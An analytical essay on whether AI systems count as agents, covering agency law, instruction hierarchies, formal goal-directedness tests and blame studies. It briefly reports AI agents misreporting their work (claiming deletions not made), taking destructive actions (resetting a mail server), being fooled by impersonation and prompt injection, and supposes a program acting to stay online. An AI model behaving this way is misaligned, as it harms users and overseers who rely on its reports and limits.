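Economists use "agent" more loosely. In a 1976 paper that Powell quotes, Michael Jensen and William Meckling defined agency as a contract under which people engage someone to perform a service for them and delegate some decisions to that person. Economists mainly study what goes wrong when the agent has different goals from the principal and knows more, which they call the principal-agent problem.

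Suppose an estate agent earns a 2% commission. A buyer offers $300,000 for a house, and another month of viewings would probably bring $310,000. Waiting would earn the seller an extra $9,800 but the estate agent only $200, so she may advise the seller to accept the first offer. The seller could ignore bad advice if he knew the market as well as she does, and he could safely trust her if they both gained equally from waiting.

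Principals usually respond by changing how they pay the agent, checking her work, or penalising her when she lets them down. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt argues that these methods may not work on AI agents, which operate at great speed and scale and make decisions that people can't interpret. He discusses an instruction to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The instruction doesn't specify which ways of making money are acceptable, when the AI agent must report back, or whether it may delegate work to other agents. Kolt wants new technical and legal infrastructure to make AI agents' activities more visible and to settle who is liable for them.

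A program may not have interests that could differ from its user's. Sometimes it does the wrong thing only because the instruction was incomplete. At other times the company behind it wants something the user doesn't, such as to steer shoppers towards a sponsor's products. The economists' principal-agent problem then arises between the user and the company, which uses the program to pursue its own interests.

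Desai and Riedl think agency law is useful mainly as a list of harms to prevent. A human agent obeys partly because she fears losing money or her job. Software has no such fear, so Desai and Riedl would limit what it can do. One way is through an application programming interface (API), the set of requests that one program will accept from another. A human programmer with a password could ignore an instruction not to delete a database's records. But if an AI agent can reach the database only through an API that accepts no requests to delete records, it can't delete them, whatever it has concluded.

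This works well for narrow jobs such as buying a book, where the seller decides which requests to accept. It helps less with a coding assistant, because developers often let it run almost any command on a computer. Desai and Riedl also say that computer scientists have given too little attention to loyalty and conflicts of interest, and they want developers to train AI agents with both in mind.

### Withholding the word from all software

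Some people conclude that no software should be called an agent. The programmer Ronacher (2026) writes in *Clanker* that in everyday use an agent "decides, represents, negotiates, acts, and can be blamed". He thinks a machine can't be responsible, so the word doesn't fit. If his coding tool proposes a change to somebody's software, he has proposed it, and if the tool destroys a database, the person using it is at fault. He prefers to call such systems "clankers" because the word sounds mechanical.

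Willison agrees with Ronacher about the facts but keeps "agent" as engineers' jargon. He says that human beings form their own goals, act on them and take responsibility, and that AI agents, "despite the name", can do none of these things. He and Ronacher therefore disagree about vocabulary, since both would hold the same person accountable for the lost database.

Agency law supplies two other reasons for excluding software. One is the requirement of consent. Desai and Riedl point out that people build an AI agent and start it running, so there is no agreement between the two sides. Developers train language models to decline certain kinds of request, so a model's refusals aren't clearly a withholding of consent, though they can look like it. A model also can't negotiate terms or resign. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to an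 employee but concedes that Claude doesn't consent or quit as a human employee can.

The other reason is that software can't owe duties. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, go through the duties in turn and find that AI agents fail at each:

- **Loyalty.** In tests of 23 language models, most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents.
- **Disclosure.** An AI agent assured a researcher that it had deleted some names, which were still in the text it was working from.
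- **Care.** Another reset a whole mail server to delete one email.
- **Obedience.** An impostor obtained administrator access just by copying the owner's display name.

These are good reasons not to trust an AI agent with much, but they don't show that it isn't an agent. A lawyer who loses her client's documents is still the client's agent, which is why the client can sue her. Cheong and colleagues have a better argument, which is that duties turn into design specifications when software does the work. A human programmer has a duty to check for a backup before she deletes anything. When a coding assistant does the work, somebody has to anticipate the problem and build in the check. If nobody does, the assistant has broken no duty of its own.

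Ronacher's point about blame fits the law imperfectly. Under the Restatement, almost any person can act as an agent, and her legal capacity determines only how far she becomes liable herself. If a mother sends her ten-year-old daughter to a shop to put groceries on the family's account, the mother owes the money, though the shop probably couldn't make the daughter pay. The law distinguishes the girl from a shopping program because she is a person and can agree to go.

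### Requiring a principal who bears the consequences

A more permissive proposal is to call software an agent when an identified principal bears the consequences of what it does. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, whom Desai and Riedl quote, comes close to this when he urges people to take the word "agent" seriously "in its legal and social sense". Desai and Riedl worry that such talk could lead to legal personhood for software, which companies might use to avoid liability. But it is possible to require an accountable human or company behind every AI agent without giving the software any legal standing.

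The requirement matters because a principal who stands to lose something has a reason to supervise the agent. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that agency law lets people act through others but makes them bear the consequences. Desai and Riedl note that nobody could safely deal with an agent if principals could keep the contracts that turned out well and disown the rest.

Suppose every job a coding assistant does carries a one-in-a-thousand risk of destroying data worth $50,000. The expected loss is $50 a job. Having a developer approve every destructive command takes $5 of her time per job and prevents nine in ten of the losses, which saves $45 on average. A company that bears the losses therefore gains $40 a job by supervising, while a company that can pass them all on to its customers saves $5 a job by skipping the approvals.

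An identified principal may still have too little at stake to take precautions. If the company in this example has only $1,000, it can pay no more than that, so its own expected loss is $1 a job. The approval step would save it 90 cents and cost it $5. Anyone who wants the principal's stake to make AI agents safer must therefore find out how much the principal can pay, as well as who the principal is, and perhaps require insurance.

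### Who the principal is when several parties steer one system

The principal can be hard to identify. The standard case in agency law is one principal instructing one agent. Cheong and colleagues point out that several parties steer an AI agent at once: one company trains the language model, another may host it, a developer adds tools and standing instructions, and a user types a request. The user usually can't see or change what the others have done. Outsiders can also steer the system by hiding instructions in a document it reads, a technique called prompt injection.

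An earlier version of the paper, *Agents Aren’t Agents*, works through some examples of who would count as what in law.

| Example | The user's position | Legal agent for the user |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot looks up cheap flights | Using a tool | None, because no outsider is involved |
| An airline's own program books her a seat | An outsider dealing with the airline | None |
| A coding tool updates her blog under her name | Using a tool | None |
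| A literary agency's program offers her novel to publishers | Principal | The literary agency |

The program itself is not the user's legal agent in any of these cases. The paper also rejects treating the literary agency's program as a subagent, someone an agent appoints to do part of the work. Its reason is that a subagent must be liable to the principal and must put the principal's interests above the appointing agent's. A program can't be liable, and developers' instructions normally override users'.

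When the coding assistant deleted the database, the legal agent was the developer. She works on her employer's behalf and under its control, and the assistant was her tool. A lawyer would therefore ask whether the company had authorised her to give the assistant access that could destroy its records. Treating the developer as the agent makes the company's position clearer, but it doesn't settle whether the firm that built the assistant should share the loss.

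Wu (2026), in *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization*, considers AI programs that shop on a website through a customer's account, and proposes asking whose errand the program was running. While the program does what the customer asked, Wu would treat it as her instrument, covered by her permission to use the site. If the program's provider uses the same access to collect data for its own projects, the provider is running its own errand and needs its own permission. The test works well when the provider gains something, but it is less useful after an accident like the deletion, which served nobody's purposes.

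Employers are normally liable for harm their employees do in the course of their work, but not for harm done while acting for purposes unrelated to the employer. Cheong and colleagues think this rule fits AI agents badly, because software doesn't get drunk or leave its work to attend to private business. *Agents Aren't Agents* concludes that everything a system does should therefore count as part of its job, which would make its provider fully responsible. So the poor fit between agency law and software could increase a company's liability.

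### How developers rank instructions

AI developers have had to decide whose instructions a model should follow when instructions conflict. Anthropic's constitution names three kinds of principal: Anthropic, the operators who build products on Claude, and the users of those products. Claude should generally trust them in that order, although operators may not turn Claude against users' basic interests. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, sets out a similar "chain of command", in which OpenAI's rules come first, then developers' instructions, then users'.

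If a travel company tells its booking assistant to discuss only travel, the assistant should decline when a customer asks for help with her tax return. If a hotel's web page contains hidden text telling the assistant to send over the customer's passport number, the assistant should not obey, because under both documents a model should treat text it comes across during its work as information, not orders.

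These rankings set whose instructions a model should prioritize, but they don't assign liability. In agency law, the person who gives the instructions usually bears the consequences, but an AI developer can put its own rules first and still use its terms of service to limit what it pays when something goes wrong. Anthropic's constitution says that operators take on responsibility for appropriate use when they accept the company's usage policies. That obligation comes from the agreement and would be the same under a different ranking.

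The rankings also separate the person an agent works for from those with the most control over it, although a principal normally fills both roles. The booking assistant works on the customer's behalf, but the travel company and the AI developer have more control over it than she does. Anthropic also allows one AI system to be another's principal, as when Claude assigns work to a sub-agent. This makes sense as a rule about whose instructions to follow, but if the sub-agent destroys a database, the Claude model that assigned the task can't pay for the damage.

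### Thermostats have owners too

Requiring an accountable principal doesn't separate agents from tools, because tools have one too. If a householder wired her thermostat badly and started a fire, she would have to answer for the damage, much as she would for damage she did with a hammer.

Ronacher can accept this, because he thinks thermostats and coding assistants are both tools. People who accept that some software can be an agent can reply that an accountable principal is only one requirement, and that a system might also have to make plans or have reasons of its own. That would exclude the thermostat, but then the other requirements would distinguish agents from tools, and having a principal would only determine which of the remaining systems counted as agents.

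Supporters of this view could also say that an agent must deal with outsiders on the principal's behalf, as agents usually do in law. A thermostat that bought electricity whenever the price fell would then count as an agent, and so would an old stock-control program that reordered goods when a shop ran low. An ordinary thermostat would not, nor would a coding assistant that only edited files on its owner's computer. This requirement makes sense for a supplier who wants to know who will pay. Engineers would find it strange, because a few lines of ordering code would count as an agent and a much more capable system would not.

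### Programs with no operator

If agents need accountable principals, the program that pays for its own hosting and has no identifiable operator would not count as an agent. Yet it may be more dangerous than a similar program with an owner, since nobody supervises it or will compensate the people it harms. Safety rules that applied only to "agents" would not cover it. *Machines Without Principals* acknowledges that it is hard to think of a machine as anything other than some person's agent, but suggests that fully autonomous machines may force the law to decide liability on another basis.

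One reply is that somebody must have started the program, so investigators should look for that person. But that person may have died, or their company may have closed. Under the Restatement, a human agent's actual authority ends when she learns that her principal has died, and she should then stop acting for him, but a program on a timer would keep running. The law could still hold people liable for releasing such a program, but only if they were alive and someone could trace them.

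Powell describes another possibility, proposed by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern, which is to use the flexible laws of some American states to set up a limited liability company with no members and put software in charge of it. People could sue this company, and a court could take its money. But the program would run the company, so nobody would have the control over the program that the Restatement requires of a principal. The company would also have no owner or director who would supervise the program to avoid losing the money.

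The best reply is that a program doesn't gain permission to run by not counting as an agent. The police can tow an abandoned car because no owner has come forward, and legislators could write similar rules for software without an operator. Such rules would answer the worry about safety as long as they didn't depend on the word "agent". But someone testing what the program can do would still need a word for a system that pursues goals by itself, and "agent" in the acting sense is the obvious one.

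### People who act for themselves

Free agents are the obvious counterexample to the claim that every agent needs a principal. A woman who plants a tree in her own garden, for instance, acts for nobody else.

Defenders of the requirement could say that she is her own principal. Agency in law takes two people, so this can only be a metaphor. It presumably means that she can explain why she planted the tree, pay for the neighbour's fence if the tree falls on it, and accept a penalty if she broke a rule. The requirement then becomes that an agent must be accountable, either directly or through somebody else. But a toddler who throws her spoon across the kitchen is acting, even though she isn't accountable and her parents didn't ask her to throw it.

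Applying the requirement only to machines is more reasonable. Most adults can answer for themselves and machines can't, so somebody should answer for each machine that people put to work. This is a good rule for companies that deploy AI agents, but it doesn't determine which machines can act. The coding assistant would have deleted the same database even if the company that deployed it had gone out of business and could no longer answer for it.

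## Tests that separate an agent from a thermostat

Researchers usually judge whether a system can act by studying its behaviour and ignoring its owner. Since 2018, computer scientists have turned this approach into formal tests. Three of the best known build on Dennett's intentional stance but give different results for the thermostat.

### Whether a goal or a rule explains more

People can describe anything a system does with either a rule or a goal. A rule, such as "if the room is cold, turn on the heater", gives an output for each input. A goal, such as a warm room, explains the same output as the best way to achieve it. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, call a system a device if a rule explains its behaviour better and an agent if a goal does.

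They compare the two with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The observer starts by giving "device" and "agent" an equal chance. Many rules and goals are possible, and shorter ones start out more probable. In the idealised version of the test, a description that takes *L* bits to write down gets a weight of 2<sup>−L</sup>, so each extra bit halves it. The observer then watches the system and calculates

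*P(agent) = M<sub>g</sub> / (M<sub>g</sub> + M<sub>d</sub>)*

*M<sub>g</sub>* is the probability that all the goals together gave to what the system did, and *M<sub>d</sub>* is the same for the rules.

A falling stone is a device on this test, because Newton's laws predict its curved path directly, while saying that it wants to reach the ground leaves the curve unexplained. AlphaGo's move-proposing network is more like an agent, even when it only reacts to the board without searching through future moves. Writing out its rule would take a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at Go" is short. So a system doesn't have to look ahead to be an agent on this test.

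Orseau and colleagues put the thermostat on a "knife edge" because its rule and its goal are about equally simple. If each takes 30 bits to write down and predicts the switching perfectly, the probability that the thermostat is an agent is one half. If the goal took three bits more than the rule, the rule would be eight times as probable, and the probability of an agent would fall to one in nine. Further observation wouldn't change these probabilities, since both descriptions predict the same behaviour. When descriptions are this short, the result depends heavily on the language the observer writes them in.

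To try out the test, Orseau and colleagues moved a triangle around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The possible rules chose each move based on the triangle's last move and whatever was in front of it. The possible goals were the balloons. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the rules explained its path hundreds of millions of times better than the goals did. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the goals explained its path about 940 times better than the rules did. The test also classified the triangle as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away, so an agent doesn't have to be efficient.

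In one case, the verdict depended on which explanations the observer considered. The triangle headed for one balloon, then turned towards another. A device was the better explanation if agents could have only one goal, but an agent was the better explanation if agents could occasionally change goals. An observer who hasn't considered the right goal may therefore mistake an agent for a device. That risk is small with four balloons but much larger with a language model. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, note that Orseau and colleagues tried their method only in small grids.

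### Whether the system would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue against the earlier test with the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is ideal for stopping the water, so an observer who considers only what it does might conclude that this is its goal. They also object that a system's single choice between two options is already so simple that no goal could describe it more briefly.

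Their own test defines an agent as a system that would change its policy, meaning its way of choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A firm would probably set a different price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. The rock fails the test because it would stay the same size even if the pipe were wider.

"Discovering Agents" uses the example of a mouse that starts on the middle square of an icy three-square track and can head left or right. It reaches the square it heads for 75% of the time and otherwise slips to the opposite one. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time and on the left otherwise. If the mouse heads right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1, or 70%. If it heads left, its chance is 30%. Suppose somebody changes the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time. Heading right now gives it a 30%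 chance and heading left gives it 70%. A mouse that has had time to learn about the new ice will head left, which suggests that it used to head right because doing so usually got it the cheese.

Experimenters can use the same method to find out what the mouse is after. If they hand out cheese at random, regardless of where the mouse ends up, the mouse should stop adjusting to the ice. That would show that its position mattered only as a way to get cheese. They can also check that the mouse stops adjusting when its choices no longer have any effect. If it kept adjusting, something other than the consequences of its choices would be changing its behaviour.

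Suppose an electrician reverses the heater's wiring, so that the thermostat's "on" signal turns the heater off. On a cold evening the thermostat signals for heat, the heater goes off and the room gets colder, but the thermostat keeps signalling for heat all night. Kenton and colleagues, whose version of the example has a heater that cools the room, conclude that the thermostat is not an agent because it doesn't adapt. But its designer would have designed it differently if she had known about the change, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent.

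They reach the same conclusion about most programs trained by reinforcement learning. After training, engineers usually freeze the program, so it keeps doing what worked before. The training process counts as an agent because it would have produced a different program in a different environment, but the frozen program generally doesn't count as one. Butlin does count the frozen program as an agent, because he thinks having learned in the right way is enough. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, ignore how a machine was created and ask whether someone can consistently interpret its internal states as beliefs about things it can't observe directly. Even a machine with no outputs can be interpreted this way, as influencing a hidden world.

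Kenton and colleagues' test also helps classify thermostats that forecast. If the signal for heat began to cool the room, a thermostat with a fixed model of the building would keep predicting that the signal would warm it, so it would fail the test. A thermostat that revised its model after each reading could discover the change and reverse its signals. Under this test, a thermostat's ability to correct its forecasts matters more than how far ahead it can forecast.

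*Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) develops this definition into three requirements. A system must choose actions that serve an objective, represent how its actions lead to outcomes, and adapt when that relationship changes. The paper excludes the thermostat because a thermostat only reacts to temperature readings. Its designers knew how heating works, but the thermostat contains no model of it and cannot adapt. A language model does better because it can adjust to earlier parts of a conversation, although its weights stay the same.

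It isn't always clear what counts as giving a system the chance to adapt. A householder will usually change what she does if someone tells her that the wiring is reversed. Nobody can tell a thermostat this, except perhaps by swapping its own wires, which seems more like rebuilding it. Describing the change in a prompt seems to tell a language model about it, while retraining the model could count as either telling or rebuilding. Kenton and colleagues' test gives different results depending on whether the observer counts retraining as a chance to adapt.

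### How well a goal predicts each choice

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) raise a more technical problem in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*. Kenton and colleagues' procedure requires an observer to label some variables as "mechanisms", such as how slippery the ice is, and others as ordinary events, such as where the mouse lands. There is no definition of a mechanism, and the procedure classifies the same mouse as an agent with the labels and as a non-agent without them. *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, therefore replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score that doesn't need the labels.

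The score, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), measures how much better someone can predict a system's choices by supposing that it has a certain goal than by guessing. For every level of success that the system could have, the method finds the most random way of choosing that would achieve it. This avoids assuming anything about the system beyond the goal and its competence, and it means that clumsy agents can count as well as perfect ones. The score uses whichever of these predictions fits the system best:

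*MEG = average of log p − log(1/n)*

Here *p* is the probability the prediction gave to the system's actual choice, and *n* is the number of options. If there are several choices, the method adds their scores. Base-2 logarithms give an answer in bits.

Suppose a room is either too cold or too warm, and a thermostat turns the heater on or off. The goal is a comfortable room. The thermostat's switch sometimes sticks, so it sets the heater correctly only 90% of the time. The best prediction gives the correct setting a probability of 0.9 and the wrong one 0.1. The average logarithm of the probability given to the actual setting is then 0.9 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.9 + 0.1 × log<sub>2</sub> 0.1, or −0.469. Guessing gives each setting a probability of ½, so its average is log<sub>2</sub> ½, or −1. The thermostat's score is the difference between the two averages, 0.531 bits.

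A perfect thermostat scores 1 bit, the maximum for a choice between two options. A person who operated the heater by hand and always chose correctly would score the same. A thermostat that was right 80% of the time would score 0.278 bits, and one that was right half the time would score 0.

If the electrician reverses the wiring, the perfect thermostat makes the wrong choice every time, but it still scores 1 bit because we can accurately predict its choices from the goal of a comfortable room. MacDermott and colleagues defend this result by arguing that such consistent failure is unlikely to be an accident. They also suggest that anyone who dislikes the result can give negative scores to systems that do worse than chance, so the thermostat would score −1.

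MacDermott and colleagues prove that a system can't be goal-directed towards something it can't affect, so the score falls to zero if the heater stops working. Yet the thermostat responds to each temperature reading in the same way whether the heater is working, reversed or broken. The score depends on how the thermostat fits its surroundings, so identical thermostats in different houses can get different scores.

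Reversing the wiring has a different effect on Orseau and colleagues' test. The rule still predicts every signal, but the goal no longer does, so an observer would soon conclude that the thermostat was a device, unless they thought it was an agent with a mistaken belief about the heater. The table shows the results for the thermostat and for a timer that runs the heater for half the day, whatever the temperature. The results assume that the room is equally likely to be cold whether the timer is on or off.

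| | Goal or rule? | Would it adapt? | MEG score for a comfortable room |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | About even | No | 1 bit |
| Thermostat with reversed wiring | Rule | No | 1 bit, or −1 if failure counts as negative |
| Timer | Rule | No | 0 bits |

MEG clearly separates a thermostat from a timer, the same distinction that Rosenblueth and colleagues drew using feedback. It doesn't separate a thermostat from a person, and it was never meant to. Of the three tests, only the one about adapting firmly excludes an ordinary thermostat.

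MacDermott and colleagues also tried their measure on a program moving around a grid of 40 squares with a cliff along one edge. The program's score fell as it moved at random more often. In another experiment, they enlarged the target area from one square to four. The program's score for reaching the target fell from 37.8 to 18.9, even though it still followed the best possible policy. When a goal is easy to reach, success is weaker evidence that a system is pursuing it. For example, if a thermostat keeps a house above freezing in a mild climate, an observer has little reason to think it is trying to prevent frost.

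They admit that the score depends heavily on what the observer chooses to measure. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation can get the maximum score if the observer treats the system's own output as its goal. The timer would get full marks for having its switch in certain positions at certain times. For the same reason, they write, measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it produces wouldn't be very informative. An observer could also miss the variable a system is really pursuing and give it too low a score. And because the scores for separate choices add up, a higher total may only mean that the observer watched for longer. A perfect thermostat could score as much as 100 bits over 100 choices.

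### Where the system ends

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025), Abel and colleagues, who study reinforcement learning, argue that a system's agency can be measured only relative to a chosen frame of reference. A passenger asleep on a train is moving relative to the track but not relative to her seat, so it makes no sense to ask whether she is really moving. Abel and colleagues think the same is true of asking whether a thermostat is really an agent.

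"Agency Is Frame-Dependent" starts from conditions like the three that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, and adds that an agent must adapt. It argues that before applying these conditions, an observer must choose where the system ends, which variables count as causes, and which goals are meaningful. To decide whether a system adapts, the observer must also choose what counts as a change in its behaviour and what is only the same behaviour in response to a new input. If every condition depends on a choice like this, then whether the system counts as an agent does too.

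Kenton and colleagues had already noticed something similar, writing that whether a variable is a decision or a goal is "frame-dependent", because it depends on which other variables are in the model. One of their examples is a common reinforcement learning design in which one component, the critic, estimates how much reward each action will bring, and another, the actor, chooses actions using those estimates. A detailed model of the program contains two agents, since the critic aims at accurate estimates and the actor aims at whatever the critic rates highly. A less detailed model contains a single agent that tries to get rewards. Both models are accurate, but an engineer who included the critic and failed to treat the actor as an agent would wrongly conclude that the program wasn't trying to influence its surroundings.

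Another of Kenton and colleagues' examples is more awkward for the view that an agent needs a principal. A robot helps a person and has exactly the same goal as she does. Their procedure distinguishes agents by goal, so it assigns the robot's and the person's decisions to one agent. The more faithfully a system serves its principal, the harder it is for the procedure to tell the two apart. Kenton and colleagues treat the merging of robot and person as an error and hope to correct it.

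Abel and colleagues' argument still allows some answers to be better than others. Once an observer has chosen a boundary and a goal, whether the thermostat adapts to a reversed heater is a matter of fact. Some boundaries are also much more useful than others. A bacterium's membrane is a natural choice, for example, though a doctor predicting how an infection will spread might reasonably treat a whole colony as the system.

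Whether the coding assistant passes Kenton and colleagues' test can depend on whether the system includes the harness. Suppose somebody alters the developer's computer so that the command for saving a change discards it. The language model alone cannot discover this, though it might suggest a different command if the prompt described the problem. With the harness, the assistant can save a change, read the file again, find the change missing and try something else. It then passes the test within a single run, at least for alterations that show up in its tools' output.

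Even this depends on what counts as the assistant's policy. The model's weights are frozen, so it computes the same function from text to text all day. If that function is the policy, the assistant never adapted and only received different input, but if the policy is how it saves files, the assistant did adapt. Abel and colleagues think an observer has to choose what counts as the policy before deciding whether a system adapts.

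The widest boundary would include the whole deployment, with the company's staff, the permissions they set and the logs they read. This system can adapt to things the assistant doesn't detect. For instance, after the assistant deleted the database, the staff could take away its permission to delete anything. The deployment clearly passes the test, but largely because it includes people. An evaluator who reports that an AI product adapts should therefore say whether anyone was adjusting it during the test.

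### Tests of language models

Everitt and colleagues tested language models directly in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), but they used "goal-directedness" in a slightly different sense, to mean how fully a model uses its abilities to pursue a goal that somebody has given it. A model may fail a task because it can't do one of the steps, or because it can do them all but gathers too little information or stops too early. To separate these causes, they tested the models on subtasks, used the results to predict how well each model could do on the whole task, and compared the prediction with its actual performance.

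Suppose a model's task is to build a tall tower from blocks. Stacking at random gives a tower of 20 centimetres, and the model's results on measuring and stacking suggest that it could reach 60. If it builds a 50-centimetre tower, it has achieved 30 of the 40 centimetres it could have added to the random result, or 75%.

Everitt and colleagues tested models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic and found that most were not fully goal-directed. Prompts urging the models to try harder made only a moderate difference. A model's goal-directedness was distinct from its overall performance and fairly consistent across tasks, which suggests that the measure reflects something about the model as well as the task.

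A thermostat would probably score higher on this measure than any of the models, because it has very little ability but uses all of it whenever the room is cold. People also often do less than they could, so a low score is poor evidence that a language model isn't an agent. The results cover only models from early 2025 or earlier. The experimenters also set all the goals, so the results don't show whether the models had any others.

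Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, propose a broader measure, the Functional Intentionality Test, for people who have to decide how closely to supervise an AI system. It draws on the signs that courts and philosophers have used to infer what someone intended. A rater gives the system between 0 and 4 points on each of five dimensions:

- **Purpose:** its behaviour has a stable objective.
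- **Foresight:** it anticipates the consequences of what it does.
- **Volition:** it starts things without a prompt.
- **Temporal commitment:** it keeps to a plan over time and through interruptions.
- **Coherence:** its steps and explanations fit its ends.

The average determines a level from 0 to 4. A system reaches level 1 at an average of 1, level 2 at 2, level 3 at 3 and level 4 at 3.6. Chiappetta and Mahari want supervision to increase with the level. They think developers can often keep a system at level 1 or 2 by limiting its memory, its planning or its freedom to use tools.

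They give only one example, a hypothetical program that drafts contracts for a lawyer, and score it at about 3.0. The scores in the next table apply one possible reading of their descriptions to the thermostat and two versions of the coding assistant.

| | Thermostat | Coding assistant | Coding assistant with no foresight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Foresight | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Volition | 0 | 3 | 3 |
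| Temporal commitment | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Coherence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Average | 2.0 | 3.0 | 2.6 |
| Level | 2 | 3 | 2 |

The thermostat reaches level 2 because it never stops pursuing its objective. A stricter rater who gave it one point for coherence would put it at level 1. The more serious problem is that the assistant with no foresight gets a lower level than the ordinary one, and therefore less supervision, even though it is more likely to delete a database without considering the consequences. Chiappetta and Mahari partly address this by recommending extra limits for systems with high volition and commitment but little foresight. A supervisor would have to check the separate scores to know when to apply those limits.

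The paper describes the test as a proposal, "not a validated benchmark". Nobody has yet shown that different raters would give the same scores, and a system might behave differently during evaluation than in use. For now, the test is more useful as a checklist than as a score.

Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, proposes measures for use after something has gone wrong. One estimates a system's agency, roughly how far its choices could have changed the chance of the outcome. Another, the intention quotient, estimates how close its choices came to making the outcome as likely as possible. He hopes such an analysis will help investigators determine responsibility for unintended harm. It could help them distinguish an accident the coding assistant could hardly have avoided from one it did a lot to bring about.

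None of these tests measures stake or accountability. The program with no operator would get the same results if a company took it over and agreed to pay for any damage. If it always chose jobs that paid its hosting bill, the goal of staying online might predict its choices very well and earn it a high MEG score, but the score wouldn't show whether being switched off was bad for it. A regulator can use Chiappetta and Mahari's levels to judge when it is important that somebody answer for a system, but not to find out whether anybody does.

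### What counts for the AI Agent Index

People who compile lists of AI agents can't wait for researchers to agree on a test. Casper, Bailey and colleagues (2025), in *The AI Agent Index*, set out to document the agentic systems in use at the end of 2024. They declined to define "agent" and relied on four characteristics from Chan and colleagues' *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023). An agentic system has some significant combination of them:

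- **Underspecification:** it can achieve a goal without precise instructions on how to do so.
- **Directness of impact:** it can affect the world with little or no human mediation.
- **Goal-directedness:** it acts as if it were pursuing an objective.
- **Long-term planning:** it can work out a plan and carry it out step by step.

The thermostat has a direct impact and acts as if it were pursuing an objective, but its designers specified exactly what it should do at each temperature, and it makes no plans. The coding assistant has all four characteristics. Directness of impact has little to do with having a mind, but it is on the list because Chan and colleagues were writing about the harms that such systems might cause.

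Casper and colleagues then had to decide how much of each characteristic was enough. They compared systems with the chatbot ChatGPT-4o and left out any that weren't meaningfully more agentic. This excluded several products that companies were selling as agents, including ActionAgents. Indexed systems also had to handle a diverse range of tasks, so they left out programs that did only one kind of job, such as proposing code changes on request, even if those programs could plan well and affect the world directly.

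Casper and colleagues chose to index whole systems, so a language model by itself doesn't qualify, and neither do most kits for building agents. Different versions of a product share a single entry. They also used their discretion to include systems that leading companies had announced but not yet released, such as OpenAI's o3. The index contains 67 systems.

These decisions affect what the index seems to show about the industry. Casper and colleagues report that 50 of the 67 systems, or about 75%, specialised in software engineering or in operating computers, and that many "agentic" customer service systems didn't meet their criteria. If they had included 50 of those, the share would have fallen to 50 out of 117, or 43%. The next edition covers only 30 systems, which its compilers chose partly for their prominence, so the fall from 67 to 30 doesn't show a decline in the number of AI agents.

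The index's entry criteria concern only what systems can do, but each entry's 33 fields include the developer's legal name, its country and any safety policy it has published. Casper and colleagues found published safety policies for 13 of the 67 systems and outside safety evaluations for 6. Someone harmed by one of these systems could learn from its entry who built it, but would have to look elsewhere to find out who deployed it.

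## Whether calling software an agent moves blame away from people

People who want to restrict the word "agent" often worry that it moves blame away from people. Customers who hear "the agent deleted your records" may be less angry with the company that deployed it than customers who hear "we deleted your records". Timaite and Castelle suspected that companies benefit from talk of agency for this reason. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* adds that people might demand the deletion of a "rogue" chatbot when they should hold the humans who control it accountable. Air Canada tried to disown its chatbot's advice in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* and lost, but a tribunal's decision is poor evidence of how ordinary listeners react. A few psychologists have tried to measure those reactions.

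### Describing the same AI as a tool or an agent

In October 2018, Christie's sold a portrait, *Edmond de Belamy*, for $432,500 and told the public that an artificial intelligence had created it. The Paris art collective Obvious had selected, printed and sold the picture. Much of the code apparently came from a 19-year-old programmer, Robbie Barrat, who received none of the money. *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments, modelled on this sale, on how people assign credit and blame.

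In the first experiment, participants recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk read a story about AI art that ended either with a sale at a prestigious auction house or with a fine for breach of copyright. They then rated how responsible the AI and four human parties were: the artist who trained the algorithm, the curator who chose the final picture, the technologist who wrote the learning algorithm, and the crowd whose work supplied the training material. Participants who saw the AI as more humanlike than the median participant did gave it an average responsibility rating of 4.75, compared with 3.03 from the rest. They also held the technologist and the crowd more responsible, and they did not hold the artist less responsible. The link between seeing the AI as humanlike and holding it responsible was stronger when the story ended in a fine (a correlation of 0.50) than when it ended in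 a sale (0.21).

That result may show only that people who see minds in machines also assign responsibility more freely. The second experiment therefore had some participants read about a tool that an artist used, and others about an AI artist that acted independently. The published statistics imply about 320 participants, compared with about 127 in the first experiment. Those who read about an agent gave more responsibility to the AI and less to the artist, as critics of the word would expect, but they also gave more to the technologist. The same shift appeared when participants divided $400,000 in awards or fines among the humans, and it didn't depend on whether the story ended well or badly.

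The worry about blame is partly right. The description moved responsibility away from the person who used the system, but some of it went to the person who made the underlying technology. When the coding assistant deletes the database, the developer and her company are roughly in the artist's position, and the firm that built the assistant is in the technologist's. If the result carries over, calling the assistant an agent would shift some blame from the deployer to the builder, so a builder that wants to avoid blame would have reason to call it a "tool" instead.

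Epstein and colleagues conclude that humanlike descriptions do not reduce the responsibility of every person involved. Participants' ratings support this, but how they divided money is weaker evidence, because they had to split a fixed sum among the humans and couldn't give any to the AI. The effect was also limited, since participants considered the artist the most accountable human under both descriptions.

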